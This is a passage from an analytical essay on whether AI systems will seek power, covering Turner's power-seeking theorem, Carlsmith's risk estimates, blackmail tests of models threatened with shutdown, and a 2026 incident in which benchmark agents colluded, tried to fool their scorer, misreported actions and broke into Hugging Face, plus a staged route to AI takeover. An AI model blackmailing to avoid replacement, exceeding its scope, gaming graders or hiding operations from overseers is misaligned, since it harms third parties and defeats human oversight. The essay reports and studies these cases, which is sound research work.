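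A machine might also gain power without anyone handing it over. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay about misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can do harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. They have human attackers in mind, but an AI agent that breaks into computers skips that process too, so their reassurance depends on such agents either not wanting to break in or not being able to.

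### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues tried to prove something about what such agents would want in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A small example contains most of the idea. A machine has two choices:

- It can go left, where it is switched off at once. Call this outcome A.
- It can go right, where it stays on and can then choose between outcomes B, C and D.

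Suppose we know nothing about the machine's goal, so we give each of the four outcomes a random score between 0 and 1. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest score. Three of the four are on the right, where the machine stays on, so a machine that always chooses the best outcome will go right three times in four. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of three, it would go right 99 times in 100.

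Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as, roughly, the best score a machine could get from there, averaged over the possible goals. That average is 1/2 if the machine goes left and 3/4 if it goes right, since the highest of three random numbers between 0 and 1 is 3/4 on average. In this sense the machine has more power on the right, even though it has gained no money or weapons.

The main theorem doesn't require random scores. Any four different scores, such as 9, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest score on the right. Turner and colleagues prove that something similar holds in a wide range of environments. When one choice leaves open all the options that another does and more, in a precise sense, most ways of shuffling the rewards favour the choice with more options. This makes Omohundro's informal argument exact for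 perfect planners.

### What the count leaves out

Two philosophers have questioned how much follows from results of this kind. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), finds that rational agents with randomly chosen desires lean towards options that leave less to chance, that preserve their desires and that give them more choices later. He concludes that these leanings support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. David Thorstad is similarly sceptical in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024).

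A central problem is that the theorem counts goals. The count tells us what a real machine will probably do only if its training was about as likely to produce one goal as another, and nobody trains machines that way. Suppose developers train a system to stop when asked, and that this succeeds nine times in ten and leaves the goal random otherwise. The chance that it goes right is then

0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075

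or 7.5%, rather than 75%. The theorem is still true, but nearly all of the answer now comes from the quality of the training.

Defenders can reply that training often produces goals nobody intended. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the standard argument that goals that go astray at random are probably bad enough to cause extinction. But unintended goals need not be random. The robot that learned to look for green doors had a goal very close to the right one, and it still delivered parcels in any town with green doors.

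In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to machines that choose imperfectly, provided that someone can easily redirect them from one goal to another. This helps with the objection that no real system is a perfect planner, but not with the objection about training, because the extended result still counts the settings a machine might have without showing which ones training will produce.

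Keeping options open is also very different from taking them away from other people. Someone who decides not to resign today keeps more options than someone who resigns, but hasn't seized power. Conflict also requires that the machine's options compete with ours. Even then, the machine may have a better choice than fighting, as states with conflicting interests usually do.

A machine with the wrong objective may still do better by cooperating with people than by trying to seize control. Suppose it expects to achieve 80% of its objective by cooperating, while seizing control would achieve all of it if the attempt succeeded and none if it failed. The machine will then try only if it thinks its chance of success is above 80%. But if people are about to replace it and it expects to achieve nothing by cooperating, any chance of success above zero makes the attempt worthwhile.

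So a wrong objective gives a machine a reason to seize power only in some circumstances, which depend on people as well as the machine. Narayanan and Kapoor's restrictions, for example, would lower *p*. The objective matters too, because a machine that can achieve nearly all of it with modest resources gains little from acquiring more. Bales, who examines how much powerful AI would disempower humans, guesses that such AI won't seek power insatiably.

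### Six premises and a number

Carlsmith tried to put the whole argument in a form that people could disagree with precisely. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks it into six premises about what happens by 2070 and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for those plans | 65% |
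| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but look attractive enough to use | 40% |
| 4. Some of those in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

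Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. Carlsmith called the estimate highly unstable, and by May 2022 had raised it to more than 10%. It doesn't take much to double the product. If premise 3 goes from 40% to 55% and premise 5 from 40% to 58%, the total is already above 10%.

These numbers are one careful person's estimates from several years ago. Premise 1 has since largely come true. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Most of the tasks involved software, and the comparable figure in March 2025 was about an hour. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. Carlsmith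 lists scientific research among the tasks that bring power. Premise 2 needs no forecast either, since companies compete to sell and use such agents.

If we set both premises to 100% and leave the rest alone, the product rises to

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

The remaining numbers have to change as well, so this is not what Carlsmith would say today. The systems Carlsmith described might have arrived at any time up to 2070. They have arrived early, which leaves less time to learn how to make them safe but lets researchers study them directly.

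Premise 3 can be partly tested by experiment. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra supports half of it, since the company had found the model attractive enough to schedule a release before its behaviour in tests fell short. The decision also counts against premise 4, because a developer declined to use such a system. No AI system has caused anywhere near a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. There is no direct evidence for premise 5, which carries as much weight in the product as premise 3.

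### Blackmail at a fictional company

Researchers at Anthropic tested for small-scale power-seeking in *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025). They had 16 models from several developers manage email at a fictional company, usually with a goal such as promoting American competitiveness. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive is having an affair and that he plans to shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon and replace it with another system.

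Many of the models threatened to expose him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a version of the story where the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict between its goal and the company's, it did not blackmail him. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.

Omohundro's argument seems to explain the blackmail, except in one variation of the experiment. Some models blackmailed the executive even when the story made clear that the new system would pursue the same goal. A machine that cared only about the goal would have had no reason to object to being replaced. The models may have valued their own continuation, or they may have been completing a familiar kind of story, in which a character learns a secret at a convenient moment and uses it.

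Critics called the tests contrived, and Anthropic conceded much of this. The scenario put the threat and the secret close together in a small set of emails and ruled out most of the harmless alternatives. Anthropic also knew of no model that had done this in real use. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which enthusiastic researchers read too much into striking anecdotes.

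The models sometimes recognized that they were being tested. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 7% of those where it stated that it was being tested. A model that behaves worse when it believes the stakes are real is more worrying than its average score suggests, but a model's remarks about what it believes are not a reliable guide to what it would do in an actual office.

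A contrived test can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, which was worth knowing in 2025, but not how often the behaviour will occur, because the researchers chose a situation that would bring it out. The most the model could gain in this test was to avoid being replaced.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, in a test that was not designed to provoke a bid for power. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a particular weakness and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had no part in the exercise.

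OpenAI initially said the agents broke in to steal the solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days examining about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and thought. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different conclusion about the motive in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

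The people who made the tasks estimated that 30% to 40% of them were impossible. Agents stuck with an impossible task began looking for ways to cheat, and within hours they had found a way to produce the right flag for any task. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag improperly. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and hoped that Hugging Face might have some clues.

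The investigators had an AI model tag the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
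| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30. The agents were trying to get a passing mark, and the table does not list takeover as a motive.

They also knew that they had gone beyond their instructions. Investigators found no agent that thought the attack was part of the task. One wondered whether it was ethical, and another refused to take part. A third asked the others whether it could email a real researcher to request access to some data, but dropped the idea after it was vetoed as social engineering. Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope but concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the agents that had been exchanging messages for some hours joined in. A handful considered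 alerting a human, but none did.

These findings have limits, most of which Wijk and colleagues describe themselves. The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and they had no time to check its tags carefully. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model, and nearly all the rest were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about, so its account of their motives may be too favourable. The agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour.

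### Was it power-seeking?

The incident fits instrumental convergence in some ways. The agents had a narrow objective, and two thirds of the sample sought infrastructure or login details because these would be useful for almost any goal. Nobody had given them a drive to acquire such things. Pinker and LeCun are right that machines do not need to inherit a lust for power, but several hundred of these agents broke into a company without one.

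The agents' behavior fits the prediction of self-preservation less well. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, many of the ExploitGym agents volunteered for experiments likely to end their runs or fail their tasks, so that the others could learn about the scorer. One reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that the sacrifice was therefore rational. Bostrom had allowed for machines that accept shutdown to serve their goal. People who watch only for machines that try to preserve themselves could miss a group whose members readily sacrifice themselves.

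Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, sees the attack as more a systems problem than an alignment problem, and objects to writers who describe the agents as if they were people. The agents had been given impossible tasks and were not properly isolated from one another. With sound tasks and proper isolation, the attack would probably not have happened. In its technical report, OpenAI drew lessons about both systems and alignment. It called for security controls that are independent of one another, and warned that reward hacking is common in training and that persistence, though valuable, can amplify misalignment.

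But weak containment explains only how the agents got out, not why hundreds of them carried on after noticing that an attack was out of bounds. Stronger containment could stop an agent whether or not it meant harm, though most people would still want to know if it did. A similar case occurred that same month, when an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project during a UK AI Security Institute test.

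The episode counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's position but does not refute it. The agents gained access that no institution had granted them, which their argument needs to rule out. But ordinary defences failed only at first. They worked after some delay, when Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and OpenAI deactivated the research model and locked it away.

### From a break-in to a lasting takeover

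The agents' break-in at Hugging Face was a harmful way to pass a test, but not a lasting seizure of power. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades losses of control by severity and duration, and on that scale the attack was serious but short. Much of the activity stopped on 12 July, when a large share of the agents' runs ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators could identify.

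Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks the distance to a takeover is smaller than this suggests. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), a personal essay, she writes that compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her route from one to the other has several stages:

1. Agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it running.
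2. They draw newer and more capable models into it, and weaken the systems that might detect it.
3. The company hands over more and more of its work to those models, until the hidden group controls how it develops AI.
4. Governments and armies have come to depend on the same models, which makes it possible to seize power by force.

Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first stage within about six months of August 2026, but gave no dates for the later stages. The third and fourth stages rely on people handing over work to machines, as Butler and Cade expected, so this modern account of misalignment still depends on the older explanation of where machines get their power.

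Her "50%" is an impression of how much of the way to takeover has been covered, not a probability, and this is hard to judge when the remaining stages differ in kind from the earlier ones. The agents cheated on a benchmark that would soon be over, and to carry out Cotra's plan they would need a goal they still cared about after it was scored. The 2026 experiments on o3 found a growing concern with what the grader wants. An agent that cares about its grade has no obvious reason to want an army, but it might want permanent control of the grading, and several of the ExploitGym projects aimed to tamper with the scorer.

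The work also continued after individual agents stopped. The agent that started the main message board passed its findings to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then gave out hundreds of assignments. A group can apparently keep a project going even if none of its members lasts more than a few days. This weakens the reassuring idea that short-lived agents cannot have long plans, but the cheating lasted only four days, while Cotra's route might take years.

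Concealment is the other missing element. At least 7% of the records contained actions that the agents had deliberately misreported, but these were small trials that the investigators could spot easily. In a shorter account of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) notes that the agents usually seemed to want to fool a scoring program rather than people. Cotra worries that the same techniques would work on human readers, and that agents using them that way might leave no clear warning. The investigators found no sign that any agent had done so, though they could not rule out misreporting too subtle for them to detect. Their inquiry stopped at 13 July, and agents went on breaking into OpenAI's own systems after that date.
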